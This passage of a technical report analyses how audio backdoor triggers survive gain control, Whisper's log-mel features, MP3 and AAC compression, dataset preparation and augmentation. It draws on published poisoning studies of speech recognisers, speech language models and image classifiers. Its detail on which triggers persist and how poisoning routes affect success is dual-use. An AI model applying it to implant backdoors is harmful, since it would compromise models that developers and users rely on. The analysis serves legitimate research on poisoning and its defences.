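A slow gain control would leave the pattern nearly intact, and a fast one would largely flatten it in long utterances. The table's values are inferred from a simplified control rather than measured. Fast control could flatten the pattern without ruining the speech, because syllables come at about four per second, and a control with a time constant of 0.1 seconds keeps about 93% of a swing in level at that rate.

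It is harder to say how far the attack success rate would fall. Cai and colleagues also tried narrower loudness ranges, and a swing from 0.3 to 1.0 (10.5 decibels) still gave rates of 83.23% to 88.76%, presumably in models trained on that swing. A model trained on the full pattern might respond less to a flattened one. The 8.8 decibels left in a short utterance could be enough for some models, but 2.6 decibels probably would not be.

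The over-the-air result doesn't answer this question, because the paper doesn't report what processing the recording device applied. Chondhekar and colleagues note that operating systems often apply noise suppression or echo cancellation to microphone audio by default, and some also control the gain. The 81% figure may therefore have been measured with some of this processing or with none.

Noise suppression could even strengthen the loudness pattern, because it turns down the quiet parts more than the loud ones. Suppose someone plays the triggered speech in a room with steady noise, and in one cell the speech is normally ten times as powerful as the noise. That ratio falls to 0.9 at the pattern's quietest point, where the Wiener gain is 0.47, and rises to 40 at the loudest, where the gain is 0.98. The difference in gain adds about 6 decibels to the swing in that cell. If the attacker instead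 alters a noisy recording digitally, the noise rises and falls with the speech, so the effect is smaller.

The frequency trigger is harder to assess because its description is ambiguous. Its control signal is a sine wave whose frequency rises from 1 to 4 cycles per second, falls and rises again. Cai and colleagues say that it simulates changes of pitch, which gain control would not affect, but they also describe the operation as "simple time-domain multiplication". Multiplying speech by such a wave would change its loudness, fading the voice out and in between two and eight times a second. Most gain controls are too slow to even out those fades, so the trigger should survive under either reading, but anyone testing it would need to check the code to see which reading is correct.

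### Volume alone as a trigger

A constant change of volume is a much poorer trigger. Lin and colleagues multiplied each clip by a fixed factor, and the attack success rate on their audio language models was only 3.4% to 6.2% on their own test set. Poisoning more of the training data did not help, and the rate never exceeded 11.9% on three other sets of harmful requests.

The paper concludes that current audio encoders are not very sensitive to volume. The models may also have had no way to identify the trigger. People naturally speak at different volumes and distances from the microphone, so a loud clip might not be a triggered one. After training on the volume trigger, the models failed to refuse 6% to 18% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with at most 2.1% after training on the speed or emotion trigger. We would expect this if the models couldn't tell recordings with the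 trigger from those without it, and learned a little of the attacker's behaviour for both.

The loudness pattern avoids this problem because the model can compare loud and quiet parts within the same recording. But the two studies also used different kinds of model, and Lin and colleagues did not try a changing volume, so the pattern might fail on audio language models too. Gain control also weakens a trigger that multiplies the whole clip's volume by a constant factor. Once the control settles, it brings loud and quiet clips to about the same level, so even a model that had learned the trigger would no longer receive it.

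## What part of a trigger remains in mel-filterbank features?

Log-mel features record the energy in each frequency band in each short frame, so a trigger remains if it noticeably changes those energies. Loud clicks and pitch changes do this, but very faint tones may not, and small frequency shifts near the top of the speech band barely change them. Although the features discard phase, phase triggers still work on models that receive only features, probably because changing a sound's phase also changes the energies in overlapping frames. The success rates in this section come from backdoored models, but most of the explanations are inferences from signal processing.

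### From waveform to features in Whisper

The following calculation uses Whisper's default settings of 16,000 samples per second, a Fourier transform of 400 samples, a step of 160 samples and 80 mel bands, as listed in the *WhisperAudioConverter* documentation for the machine-learning library Keras.

1. Cut the waveform x into frames of 400 samples (25 milliseconds), starting a new frame every 160 samples (10 milliseconds). Fade each frame in and out with a Hann window, w[n] = ½(1 − cos(2πn/400)).
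2. Measure how strongly frame t contains each frequency with a Fourier transform, Xₜ[k] = Σₙ x[160t + n] · w[n] · e^(−2πikn/400). The index k runs from 0 to 200 and stands for a frequency of 40k Hz.
3. Square the magnitude, Pₜ[k] = |Xₜ[k]|². Each X is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase, and this step discards the phase.
4. Add up the energy in each of 80 overlapping bands, Eₜ[m] = Σₖ Hₘ[k] · Pₜ[k], where Hₘ is a triangular weight that peaks at the centre of band m.
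5. Take the logarithm, Lₜ[m] = log₁₀(max(Eₜ[m], 10⁻¹⁰)).
6. Raise very low values to a floor and rescale, Fₜ[m] = (max(Lₜ[m], Lmax − 8) + 4) ÷ 4, where Lmax is the largest value of L in the whole input.

The result is 8,000 numbers per second of audio, half the number of samples. Newer versions of Whisper keep more detail. The v3 models use 128 bands, according to onnxruntime's software change note *Update number of mel bins for whisper model*.

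### A 100 Hz shift at 300 Hz and at 7 kHz

The mel scale sets the spacing of the bands. The version behind Whisper's filters is

mel(f) = 3f ÷ 200 below 1,000 Hz, and 15 + 27 · ln(f ÷ 1,000) ÷ ln 6.4 above it

The band centres are equally far apart in mels, so in hertz they get further apart as the frequency rises. Each triangle stretches from the centre of the band below to the centre of the band above. For 80 bands between 0 and 8,000 Hz, the formula gives:

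| | Near 300 Hz | Near 7,000 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between band centres | 37 Hz | About 270 Hz |
| Width of one band | 74 Hz | About 540 Hz |
| Bands crossed by a 100 Hz shift | 2.7 | 0.4 |

A tone that moves from 300 to 400 Hz leaves its original band completely. A tone that moves from 7,000 to 7,100 Hz stays between the same two band centres, 6,861 and 7,129 Hz, and only the upper band's share of its energy changes, from about 52% to 89%. A model could still detect that change in a loud, pure tone. But speech around 7 kHz is mostly hiss, which spreads over many frequencies, so moving it by 100 Hz would hardly change the total energy in a band 540 Hz wide.

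The 128 bands of the v3 models are closer together, about 170 Hz apart near 7 kHz. They add little detail at 300 Hz because the Fourier transform produces only one value every 40 Hz.

The wide upper bands don't obscure pitch triggers, because raising the pitch multiplies every frequency by the same factor. Raising it by five semitones moves a 300 Hz component by 100 Hz and a 5,000 Hz component by about 1,670 Hz. Any component above 1,000 Hz moves up by 7.5 bands. Xiong and colleagues reran the earlier attack that combines raised pitch with a short, loud signal, and its attack success rate was between 99.84% and 100% on three speaker recognisers and two datasets. They didn't test the pitch change without the added signal, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the success was due to pitch.

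### What the logarithm hides

The floor in step 6 limits how faint a trigger can be. The rule appears in a copy of Whisper's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The program finds the largest log energy, subtracts 8 and raises every lower value to that level. Because the logarithm is base 10, the floor is 80 decibels below the largest value, a factor of 100 million in energy. A trigger doesn't change the features at all if its cells all lie below the floor, both with and without the speech.

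(The floor also fixes the range of the features. Mintlify's *log_mel_spectrogram*, a documentation page for the code, gives this as approximately 0 to 1, but by the formula the loudest value and the floor can be 2 units apart.)

The limit varies slightly with frequency. Whisper's filters scale each band's energy down in proportion to the band's width, which lowers a tone at 7 kHz by about 9 decibels relative to one at 300 Hz. If the loudest sound is a 300 Hz component of a vowel, a 7 kHz tone therefore reaches the floor when it is only about 71 decibels weaker. A door slam elsewhere in the same input raises the maximum, and so raises the floor for a faint trigger several seconds away.

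Few of the triggers discussed so far are anywhere near that faint. In most rooms the background noise is less than 80 decibels below the speech, so a trigger faint enough for the floor to erase would already be far below the noise.

The logarithm has a larger effect on ordinary triggers, because the change in a cell's value depends on how strong the trigger is relative to the sound already there. Nafez and colleagues hide a noise burst at least 22 decibels below a word. In a cell where the speech is 22 decibels stronger than the burst, the burst can raise the level by at most 0.66 decibels, or 0.017 units of Whisper's features. In a cell where the background is 40 decibels weaker than the burst, it raises the value by a full unit, about 60 times as much. A quiet trigger therefore changes the features much more in the gaps in speech, between words or between the overtones of a vowel, than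 where it overlaps strong speech.

A constant volume change survives the calculation. Doubling the amplitude quadruples the energy, which adds 0.15 to every value above the fixed minimum in step 5. Some other systems subtract each band's average over the recording, which removes a constant volume change but keeps a pattern that rises and falls.

Whisper would, however, make the silent version of PaddingBack ineffective. This attack adds 37.5 milliseconds of digital silence to the end of a clip. Whisper pads any recording shorter than 30 seconds with zeros to reach that length, so the attacker's zeros replace some that Whisper would have added, and the model receives identical input with and without the trigger. This follows from the code, but Ye and colleagues attacked speaker recognisers, which don't necessarily pad their input this way.

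### One more transform gives MFCCs

Many older and smaller speech models use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the outline of the log-mel values across the bands. A cosine transform computes them from each frame:

cₜ[j] = Σₘ Lₜ[m] · cos(πj(m − ½) ÷ M)

where M is the number of bands. Coefficient 0 gives the overall level, the next few give the broad shape, and the later ones give finer and finer ripples. The transform loses nothing if the software keeps all M coefficients, but it usually keeps only the first 13 to 40.

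Keeping only the lower cepstral coefficients blurs triggers that occupy a narrow frequency band. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an older attack on speaker verification that adds quiet noise, concentrated at one frequency, after the speech. If such a sound raises one of 80 mel bands by 40 decibels and the software keeps 13 coefficients, the spectrum they represent rises by only about 6.5 decibels in that band (13/80 of 40), and the rest of the retained change is spread over other bands. A trigger that alters the broad shape of the spectrum, such as a different voice, should lose much less. These estimates are calculated from the transform, not measured on a backdoored model.

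### How phase leaves a mark on magnitude

A phase trigger could not work on a model that received only one isolated frame, because multiplying Xₜ[k] by e^(iφ) changes its phase but not |Xₜ[k]|². But neighbouring frames share most of their samples. An attacker who edits the phases frame by frame must then combine the frames into one waveform, and the edited frames may have different values for the samples they share.

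Suppose two neighbouring frames contribute equally to a stretch of a steady tone with amplitude A. If their phases differ by Δ from what would make them agree, the sum is a tone with amplitude

A · cos(Δ ÷ 2)

With no phase difference, the tone keeps its full amplitude. At 90 degrees its amplitude falls to 71%, which halves its energy, and at 180 degrees the two contributions cancel.

This can happen when an attacker writes the same phase into every frame. A 100 Hz tone completes one cycle in the 10 milliseconds between frame starts, so its phase should be the same at the start of every frame and the edit does no damage. A 125 Hz tone completes one and a quarter cycles, so its phase should advance by 90 degrees each time. Holding it constant puts overlapping frames 90 degrees out of phase, and the features the model later extracts contain about half the original energy at that frequency.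 In practice, more than two frames overlap at a time, so the losses differ from this simple case, but the edit still leaves a regular pattern in the magnitudes.

PhaseBack broadly works by setting the phase of chosen parts of the spectrum to predefined values. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023), which introduced the attack, points out that changing part of the frequency representation disturbs the whole waveform. Its argument for stealth is that human ears are insensitive to phase, but this doesn't imply that mel features are too.

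Delay triggers reach the features differently, by delaying some frequencies more than others. The filter settings that Xiong and colleagues published imply a delay of 11.9 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz, slightly more than one feature step, and only about 0.1 milliseconds at the lowest frequencies. The delay is at least half its maximum between about 3,730 and 4,270 Hz, which covers three or four of Whisper's mel bands.

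Without the trigger, a very short burst of sound in the middle of a frame, such as the release of a "t", makes all bands peak in that frame. The trigger delays the energy near 4,000 Hz by 11.9 milliseconds. The original frame then receives almost none of that energy, because the window fades to zero at the edges, and the next frame receives 89% of what the original frame would have. The bands near 4,000 Hz therefore peak one frame after the others. A steady vowel would hardly change, because its energy is about the same from one frame to the next.

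Room echo, the trigger that Chen and colleagues use, also moves energy into later frames, although it lasts much longer and affects all frequencies.

Two of Xiong and colleagues' three recognisers receive spectral features and still respond to the trigger at least 94% of the time, so the features must contain something that these models can learn. This is true even though the paper says the phase change is barely visible in mel spectrograms, and its example does look close to clean speech. The earlier finding that the trigger works when only the altered phase remains is compatible with this. If they computed one spectrum over the whole clip, its phase would include all the information about when each sound occurs, and short frames turn that timing into magnitudes. They don't specify the transform length for this test.

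### The delay has to be long enough

The experiment in which Xiong and colleagues changed the delay only at use fits the explanation based on frames. The model was ECAPA-TDNN, a speaker recogniser that uses spectral features, and they varied both how many times they applied the filter and how sharply it concentrated the delay. Converting both kinds of change into the largest delay in milliseconds puts the results in a single order:

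| Largest delay at use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 2.4 ms | 0.6% |
| 3.7 ms | 1.9% |
| 4.8 ms | 16.6% |
| 5.7 ms | 39.2% |
| 7.1 ms | 67.9% |
| 7.8 ms | 85.3% |
| 9.5 ms | 94.4% |
| 11.9 ms (as trained) | 98.7% |
| 16.7 ms | 99.9% |
| 61.9 ms | 95.7% |

The attack starts to work when the delay is about half the usual 10-millisecond feature step, and it nearly always succeeds at a full step. The model had trained on a delay of 11.9 milliseconds, so unfamiliarity could explain part of the decline at short delays. But the success rate also stayed low when the researchers trained new models on weak filters and tested each with its own filter. Short delays therefore seem hard for this recogniser to learn. A recogniser with a shorter feature step might learn them, and trying one would test this explanation directly.

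The table also makes it harder to explain the earlier result for the 3.4 kHz low-pass filter, which left the attack almost intact on the same recogniser. The delay at 3,400 Hz is only about 2 milliseconds, which shouldn't be enough according to the table. The filter may have had a gradual slope that weakened the sound near 4,000 Hz without removing it. In log-mel features, weakening a band subtracts a constant from its values and leaves the late peaks where they were, as long as the remaining sound stays above the noise and the floor. Xiong and colleagues don't report the slope. Alternatively, the filter may have made clips more likely to be identified as the attacker's speaker even without the trigger, though this is less likely for RawNet3, which still identified 94.13% of clean filtered clips correctly.

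Neither random delay filters nor the random phase disturbance changed the attack success rate by more than 1.5 points on any recogniser. Disturbances too small to move energy between frames should have little effect, but the paper doesn't report how strong these were.

### Waveform models are not clearly easier to attack

If feature extraction removed most of a phase trigger, a model that takes the waveform directly should be easier to attack. RawNet3 does so, while x-vector and ECAPA-TDNN use spectral features. Both Cai and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on modulation triggers, and Xiong and colleagues ran PhaseBack on all three with 5% of the training data poisoned. Xiong and colleagues also tested StealthPhase, which copies phase from a reference recording. Each pair below gives the attack success rate in percent on LibriSpeech and then on VoxCeleb1:

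| Trigger and study | x-vector | ECAPA-TDNN | RawNet3 (waveform) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseBack, Cai and colleagues | 86.19 / 85.31 | 65.76 / 63.21 | 82.56 / 81.34 |
| PhaseBack, Xiong and colleagues | 96.75 / 95.83 | 99.12 / 95.13 | 91.33 / 65.34 |
| StealthPhase, Xiong and colleagues | 87.71 / 62.49 | 73.87 / 59.42 | 77.32 / 95.73 |
| Delay trigger, Xiong and colleagues | 98.71 / 97.82 | 99.70 / 94.66 | 94.89 / 96.24 |

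RawNet3's results are not consistently higher or lower than those of the other recognisers. In the modulation paper, its PhaseBack results fall in the middle of a range from 63.21% to 86.19%. A fourth recogniser, d-vector, reached 80.78% and 76.43%. In the other paper, RawNet3 has the lowest PhaseBack rate on both datasets but by far the highest StealthPhase rate on VoxCeleb1.

Results differ more between the two studies than between recognisers within most rows. For PhaseBack on ECAPA-TDNN, the two studies' results differ by over 30 points on each dataset, even at the same poisoning rate. Comparing recognisers also can't isolate the effect of the features, because the recognisers differ in much more than their input. Isolating that effect would require training one network twice, with and without phase in its input.

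RawNet3 may also be a poor example of a model that uses phase. Its standard version begins with a bank of learned filters and passes on the magnitude of their outputs, so its later layers receive something like a spectrogram.

Xiong and colleagues set the two older attacks to edit different frequencies: about 31 to 156 Hz for PhaseBack, and everything above about 3,340 Hz for StealthPhase. A telephone band from 300 to 3,400 Hz would remove the first range completely and nearly all of the second. Nobody seems to have tested this, but both triggers should be much weaker after a phone call than the delay trigger or a change of pitch, although some of the disturbance may leak into neighbouring frequencies.

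### Triggers drawn on a spectrogram

Some attackers design the trigger as a spectrogram, a picture of energy over time and frequency, and then have to turn it into sound. Guo and colleagues note that a spectrogram without phase can't be converted directly into a waveform, so they used WaveNet, a neural network that generates audio, to produce their synthetic voice. The 2025 survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* describes a rhythm attack that stretches or squeezes the mel spectrogram and then recovers a signal from it.

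Converting a spectrogram to sound can change it, because most spectrograms don't correspond to any sound. At Whisper's settings, a spectrogram with phase contains about 40,000 numbers per second, calculated from only 16,000 samples, so the numbers can't all be chosen independently. A very short burst in the middle of one frame also appears in the frames on either side, about 20 decibels weaker, and a pure tone spreads over several neighbouring frequencies. If an attacker draws a single bright cell surrounded by silence, no waveform can reproduce it exactly, and the features computed from the converted sound will show a blurred version. A change of rhythm should lose much less, because it extends over many frames.

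If an experiment writes the trigger directly into the model's feature array, the trigger doesn't have to survive mel-filterbank extraction. The attack success rate would then apply only to an attacker with access to that array, and could overstate how much of the trigger survives in audio.

In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that such a trigger can survive as sound. They optimised a frequency pattern to stay below the background noise at every frequency and to work with different speech and starting times. They also restricted it to what ordinary phones and laptops can play. On models that recognise wake words or speakers, the attack succeeded more than 98.2% of the time in digital tests and 81.0% in physical ones.

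The physical figure includes a conversion to sound, since a loudspeaker can only play a waveform. Dividing one figure by the other gives a survival ratio of roughly 0.82, but that ratio includes the effects of the loudspeaker, room and microphone, so it doesn't measure how much the conversion alone removes.

The trigger was at least 3.54 decibels weaker than the noise, so it had at most 44% of the noise's energy. Adding it to the noise would raise the level by no more than about 1.6 decibels on average. Noise in a single spectrogram cell commonly varies by more than that from frame to frame. A model that combines many frames could still detect a pattern that stays in the same place, and this may be how the attack works. A short trigger at the same level would give the model far fewer frames to combine.

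### The same click through four encoders

Fortier and colleagues tried their typewriter click on four versions of the same speech language model, each with a different speech encoder. WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 take the waveform. Whisper takes log-mel features. The attack success rates were:

| Encoder | Input | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | Waveform | 99.20% | 99.26% |
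| HuBERT | Waveform | 90.76% | 99.12% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Waveform | 93.85% | 98.82% |
| Whisper | Log-mel features | 93.40% | 99.41% |

Whisper's results are within the range of the other encoders for transcription and highest by a small margin for emotion, so log-mel features kept enough of the click for the trigger to work. This matches the calculation, since the click was as loud as the speech, lasted about twenty frames and, in the transcription test, repeated every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds.

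Whisper had more opportunity to adapt to the click than the other encoders, because the researchers trained all 24 of its layers but only the last 15 of the others. They did this because fine-tuning only part of Whisper's encoder was unstable. They also trained each version separately on poisoned data, so the results show that a model can learn the click through any of the four encoders, but not whether the backdoor would remain if an attacker swapped the encoder afterwards.

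Another of their experiments tested whether the encoder has to learn the click. They took a WavLM encoder trained only on clean recordings, froze it and trained the rest of the model on poisoned data. The attack still succeeded 90.95% of the time for transcription and 93.09% for emotion. The clean encoder must have been passing on a usable trace of the click, even though nothing in its training had rewarded this. When they also froze the text model's trainable parts, so that only the small connector between encoder and text model could learn the backdoor, the attack succeeded 95.88% of the time for emotion but 59.00% for transcription.

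Fortier and colleagues didn't repeat this with a frozen Whisper encoder, and they used only one trigger at one volume. A click 20 or 40 decibels quieter would be a harder test of the features, particularly when speech covers it, because the logarithm shrinks it most there.

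## What if the poisoned training recordings are compressed or cleaned as well?

If processing erases the trigger from the training recordings, the model can't learn it and no backdoor forms. But if processing only alters the trigger, the model can learn the altered version, and the attack may then work better on audio that has been processed the same way. Processing can damage a trigger both when the dataset is stored and prepared and when the trained model receives audio. The most direct measurements of damage before training come from image models. For audio, the evidence is limited to a few related experiments with consistent results, and the other conclusions are inferred.

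### The history of three speech datasets

LibriSpeech holds about 1,000 hours of English audiobook readings at 16 kHz. Its creators extracted the audio from MP3 files, which are available on its download page, OpenSLR's *LibriSpeech ASR corpus*. The MP3s come from LibriVox, a volunteer audiobook project that requires one channel, 128 kbps and 44.1 kHz, according to an administrator in the forum thread *File formats?*. Readers may also clean their recordings before uploading them. LibriVox's *Noise Cleaning* guide explains how to reduce background noise and suggests treating a constant whistle with a notch filter, which removes a narrow range of frequencies. The filter would also remove a steady tone used as a trigger, but an attacker who reads the book can skip the cleaning.

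LibriTTS, a dataset for speech synthesis, uses the same MP3 sources as LibriSpeech but has a sampling rate of 24 kHz, according to OpenSLR. It can therefore hold frequencies up to 12 kHz, compared with 8 kHz for LibriSpeech. A 10 kHz trigger in an uploaded audiobook could end up in LibriTTS but not in LibriSpeech.

Common Voice is Mozilla's crowdsourced collection of recordings in which volunteers read sentences shown on a screen. The project collects and releases the clips as MP3, largely because it works through a website, as *Common Voice* (2019) explains. The English edition of March 2026, Mozilla's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026), is still in MP3. Its 3,766 hours take up 87.84 gigabytes, or about 52 kbps, which is less than half of LibriVox's rate. This compression would probably degrade a faint trigger more than an audiobook's would. According to the forum thread *About the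 sample rate*, the sample rate of new recordings dropped from 48 kHz to 32 kHz in 2020, so they can't contain a 21 kHz tone.

VoxCeleb takes its speech from online video. *VoxCeleb2* (2018) extracted more than a million utterances from YouTube videos. Its audio comes as m4a files, which normally contain AAC, and the instructions for the speech toolkit PaddleSpeech include converting these to WAV before training. A VoxCeleb2 clip has therefore probably been through lossy compression at least twice. The archive name that TensorFlow requires shows that the older VoxCeleb1 comes as WAV, but a WAV file made from an online video still has whatever damage the video's codec did.

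Whether a trigger goes through any of this depends on when the attacker adds it:

| Dataset | Trigger added before upload | Trigger added to the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | MP3, then conversion to 16 kHz | Neither |
| Common Voice | MP3 | A second MP3 encoding, if the attacker keeps the format |
| VoxCeleb2 | The video's codec, then m4a | A second m4a encoding, if the attacker keeps the format |

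Researchers download these datasets before poisoning them. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1, for example, the speech had been compressed but the trigger had not. The attack success rates in those experiments apply to an attacker who republishes a dataset or supplies processed files, and may be too high for one who uploads an audiobook or a video.

Developers often prepare a dataset further after downloading it. *Review of end-to-end speech synthesis technology based on deep learning* (2021) describes Common Voice as rather noisy and in need of denoising before use in speech synthesis. Preparation can also discard recordings. For *The Effect of Spoken Language on Speech Enhancement using Self-Supervised Speech Representation* (2023), researchers looked for the cleanest Common Voice clips by excluding single-word recordings and using VAD to separate speech from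 non-speech when judging the quality of the rest. A loud click in a pause would probably make a clip look noisier in such a test, so the researchers might drop the poisoned recording. That would lower the poisoning rate but leave the triggers in the remaining clips undamaged.

### One beep, four cases

The keyword recogniser from the start, with 500 poisoned clips among 10,000, can illustrate the difference between altering a trigger and erasing it. This time the trigger is a beep with two tones, one at 2 kHz with a strength of 1 and one at 6 kHz with a strength of 2. The processing step converts audio to a sampling rate of 8 kHz and back, which removes the higher tone.

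Suppose that the part of the model that learns the trigger is a simple weighted sum of a, the strength at 2 kHz, and b, the strength at 6 kHz. The model answers "stop" when the sum exceeds 0.5. Training gives each tone a weight in proportion to its strength in the poisoned clips, scaled so that clean clips score 0 and triggered ones score 1. The two possible training sets then give

trained on unprocessed audio: score = (a + 2b) ÷ 5

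trained on processed audio: score = a

| Training audio | Audio at use | Score of a triggered clip | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Unprocessed | (1 + 4) ÷ 5 = 1 | Works |
| Processed | Processed | 1 | Works |
| Processed | Unprocessed | 1 | Works |
| Unprocessed | Processed | (1 + 0) ÷ 5 = 0.2 | Fails |

The attack fails only when the model has learned to rely on a tone that processing later removes. If the training audio is processed too, the attack works whenever the 2 kHz tone survives, because the model can learn the trigger only from the sound that remains.

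If the trigger has no 2 kHz tone and consists only of the 6 kHz tone, the attack still works when nobody processes anything, but it fails in the other three cases. When the training audio is processed, the developer has 500 clips labelled "stop" that no longer contain the trigger. If they are spread evenly over the ten words, about 50 of the 1,000 clips of "left" have the wrong label and 950 have the right one, so the model will mostly learn the right label. The wrong labels might reduce clean accuracy somewhat, but they don't implant a backdoor.

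A real network is less predictable than this sum. It could rely mostly on the lower tone even after training on both, and then the attack would also work in the last row of the table. The attack could also fail in the third row if the extra 6 kHz tone, present when the model is used, disturbed other features. The example fits the phone-call test by Guo and colleagues, which is the closest measurement on an audio backdoor. Their attack worked better over the phone after training on simulated telephone audio.

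### Poisoned images after lossy storage

In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li and colleagues measured what happens when a whole training set goes through a codec, clean and poisoned images alike. Their attacker publishes a dataset and has no control over how the victim trains. They tested three triggers that people can barely see: FTrojan, which makes small changes to the image's frequencies, BppAttack, which uses slightly fewer colour levels, and WaNet, which warps the image a little. All three work well without compression. After JPEG, their attack success rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, were:

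| Trigger | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | 10.82% | 11.29% |
| BppAttack | 43.92% | 12.97% |
| WaNet | 73.29% | 17.37% |

A model with no backdoor would score about 11% if the test included images already in the attacker's class, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 belongs to that class. FTrojan therefore seems to have implanted no backdoor. The clean and poisoned images went through the same codec, and the test images apparently did too, so the failure did not come from training on a sharp trigger and testing on a blurred one.

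The WaNet results show why it is risky to conclude from one model that a codec has erased a trigger. Both networks trained on images with the same warp and compression, yet the attack worked far better on ResNet18. JPEG must have left something in the images that one network learned and the other mostly didn't. ResNet18's accuracy on clean images also fell to 80.58%, compared with 91.74% for an unpoisoned model. Perhaps it could not reliably distinguish warped images from normal ones and gave the attacker's label to some of both.

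An attacker who knows which codec will be used can optimise the trigger for it. Li and colleagues re-optimised a trigger called Narcissus with a neural image codec included in the optimisation. On a dataset of traffic signs, this raised the attack success rate after compression with that codec from 23.54% to 67.53%. With a different neural codec, the same trigger's success rate was only 11.07%.

They also restored much of FTrojan's effectiveness by making the encoder use more bits on the parts of the image that hold the trigger. The attack success rate on traffic signs rose from 30.61% to 89.34%, but fell to 17.87% after another round of JPEG at its default quality, so a trigger that survives storage can still be lost in the next compression. In a control experiment, the rate was 83.77% with FTrojan's trigger and 42.13% without it, so part of the gain came from the uneven compression, which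 had itself become a trigger.

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* covers compression of the inputs to a trained model. Besides the JPEG result reported earlier, Xue and colleagues found that an ordinary backdoor succeeded 6.20% of the time after JPEG 2000 and 3.97% after WebP. They then trained the model on triggered images and compressed copies of them, pushing its internal features for each pair to match. This raised the success rates to 97.69% for JPEG 2000 and 98.93% for WebP. Training with only one of the codecs also made the backdoor resistant to others not used in training.

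This looks inconsistent with the Narcissus result, where preparing for one codec didn't help with another. The difference is probably due to what each attacker controls. Xue and colleagues' attacker controls the training, so the model learns to respond to damaged triggers as it does to intact ones. Li and colleagues' attacker can only shape the trigger, so the attack depends on the victim's model learning whatever is left of it.

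The general findings of both studies should apply to audio. Compressing every training clip can prevent a backdoor from forming, a trigger tuned to one codec may fail with another, and an attacker who controls training depends less on guessing the codec. The percentages don't carry over, because the triggers in Li and colleagues' study mostly hide in fine detail that image codecs discard. Their nearest audio equivalent is a faint optimised perturbation, which is very different from a car horn, a raised pitch or a particular person's voice. LibriVox's 128 kbps is also a fairly high bitrate for a single voice, so storing a clip as an audiobook may damage a trigger much less than storing an image as a small JPEG.

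### When compression is the trigger

An attacker can also use the traces that compression leaves as the trigger. *CBA* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents such an attack on speech classifiers, designed for settings that involve audio compression. A codec's errors depend on the sound it encodes, so each recording gets a different trigger even if the settings stay the same. The attack also uses an optimisation procedure to make the trigger effective and hard to notice. According to the abstract, extensive experiments confirm the attack's efficiency and robustness, but the abstract doesn't specify the codec, the dataset, the success rates or what the attack is robust to.

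An ordinary voice note compressed by a messaging app might set off a backdoor of this kind if the model has learned to respond to general signs of compression, such as missing high frequencies. The backdoor would then activate on so many clean clips that the model's owner would probably notice. If the model has instead learned the finer errors of one codec at one setting, a voice note from a different app should not activate it, but compressing a triggered clip again could overwrite those errors and erase the trigger. The abstract's general claim of robustness doesn't show which of these the model has learned. To find out, we would need to measure how often clean clips activate the backdoor after compression with common codecs, and how often triggered clips still activate it after another round of compression.

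Image models provide examples of both activation and erasure. Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, built a backdoor that JPEG compression itself switches on, and point out that JPEG is used almost everywhere. Li and colleagues tested a version of that attack, along with another whose trigger consists of compression artefacts, on a dataset in which the clean images had been compressed too. The attack success rates on CIFAR-10 were 27.10% and 23.20%. Once every image has compression artefacts, the artefacts no longer predict the attacker's label. (Duan and colleagues had optimised the compression and the classifier together, whereas Li and colleagues used fixed JPEG settings, so the 27.10% doesn't measure the original attack.)

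If CBA's trigger also depends on the contrast between compressed and uncompressed clips, it should be weaker on a dataset such as Common Voice, where all the clean clips are already MP3s. Encoding the poisoned clips a second time, or with a different codec, could still make them stand out.

The same contrast can mislead a tester who is studying some other trigger. To add a click to Common Voice, the tester has to decode the MP3 files, insert the click and encode them again. If only the poisoned clips go through this, they are compressed twice and the clean clips once. The model might learn the extra compression damage along with the click or instead of it, and the attack success rate would then measure the wrong trigger. Decoding and re-encoding the clean clips in the same way avoids this. Li and colleagues took a similar precaution with their rescued triggers, applying the same uneven compression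 patterns to clean images as to poisoned ones.

### Training on randomly degraded copies

Developers commonly train speech models on randomly altered copies of their recordings so that the models can handle noise, poor phone lines and compression. This practice, called augmentation, may involve adding noise to one copy, filtering another and passing a third through a codec. It can affect a backdoor in two opposite ways.

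Augmentation dilutes the poisoning if the alteration erases the trigger. Suppose the trigger is only the 6 kHz tone, and the developer randomly puts half the clips through the 8 kHz conversion, with a separate random choice for each clip on every pass through the data. On an average pass, 250 of the 500 poisoned clips keep the tone. The other 250 sound clean but are still labelled "stop", which encourages the model to memorise those particular recordings instead of learning the tone. The effective poisoning rate drops from 5% to about 2.5%.

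That may not be low enough to stop the attack. With a long tone, Koffas and Conti needed far fewer than 250 poisoned recordings. On images, Li and colleagues cut the poisoning rate for one of their own triggers from 5% to 2%, and the attack success rate only went from 100% to 98.91%. Random choice also gives each poisoned clip many chances to get through. The probability that the conversion removes the tone from a given clip on all of k passes is

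0.5ᵏ

which is about 1 in 1,000 after ten passes. Nearly every poisoned clip therefore shows the model its trigger at some point. A developer who converts every clip on every pass leaves no trigger to learn.

If the alteration leaves part of the trigger, augmentation can help the attacker instead. Each degraded copy has the attacker's label, so the model learns that a blurred click, a filtered click and a noisy click all mean "stop". Krčo and colleagues measured this effect with anonymised voices. Their backdoor rarely fired on anonymised speech until the fine-tuning data included some. They chose that processing to match their later tests. A developer's random mixture of noise and codecs would match the conditions of use less closely, so it would probably help the attacker less.

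Attackers can also vary the trigger themselves, as Zhang and colleagues did with the starting time of their faint pattern. The clicks in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* work at any position in the recording, with success rates of up to 95.04% and as many as 50 target speakers. Neither result involves a codec, but both show that a trigger can work without being in exactly the same place each time.

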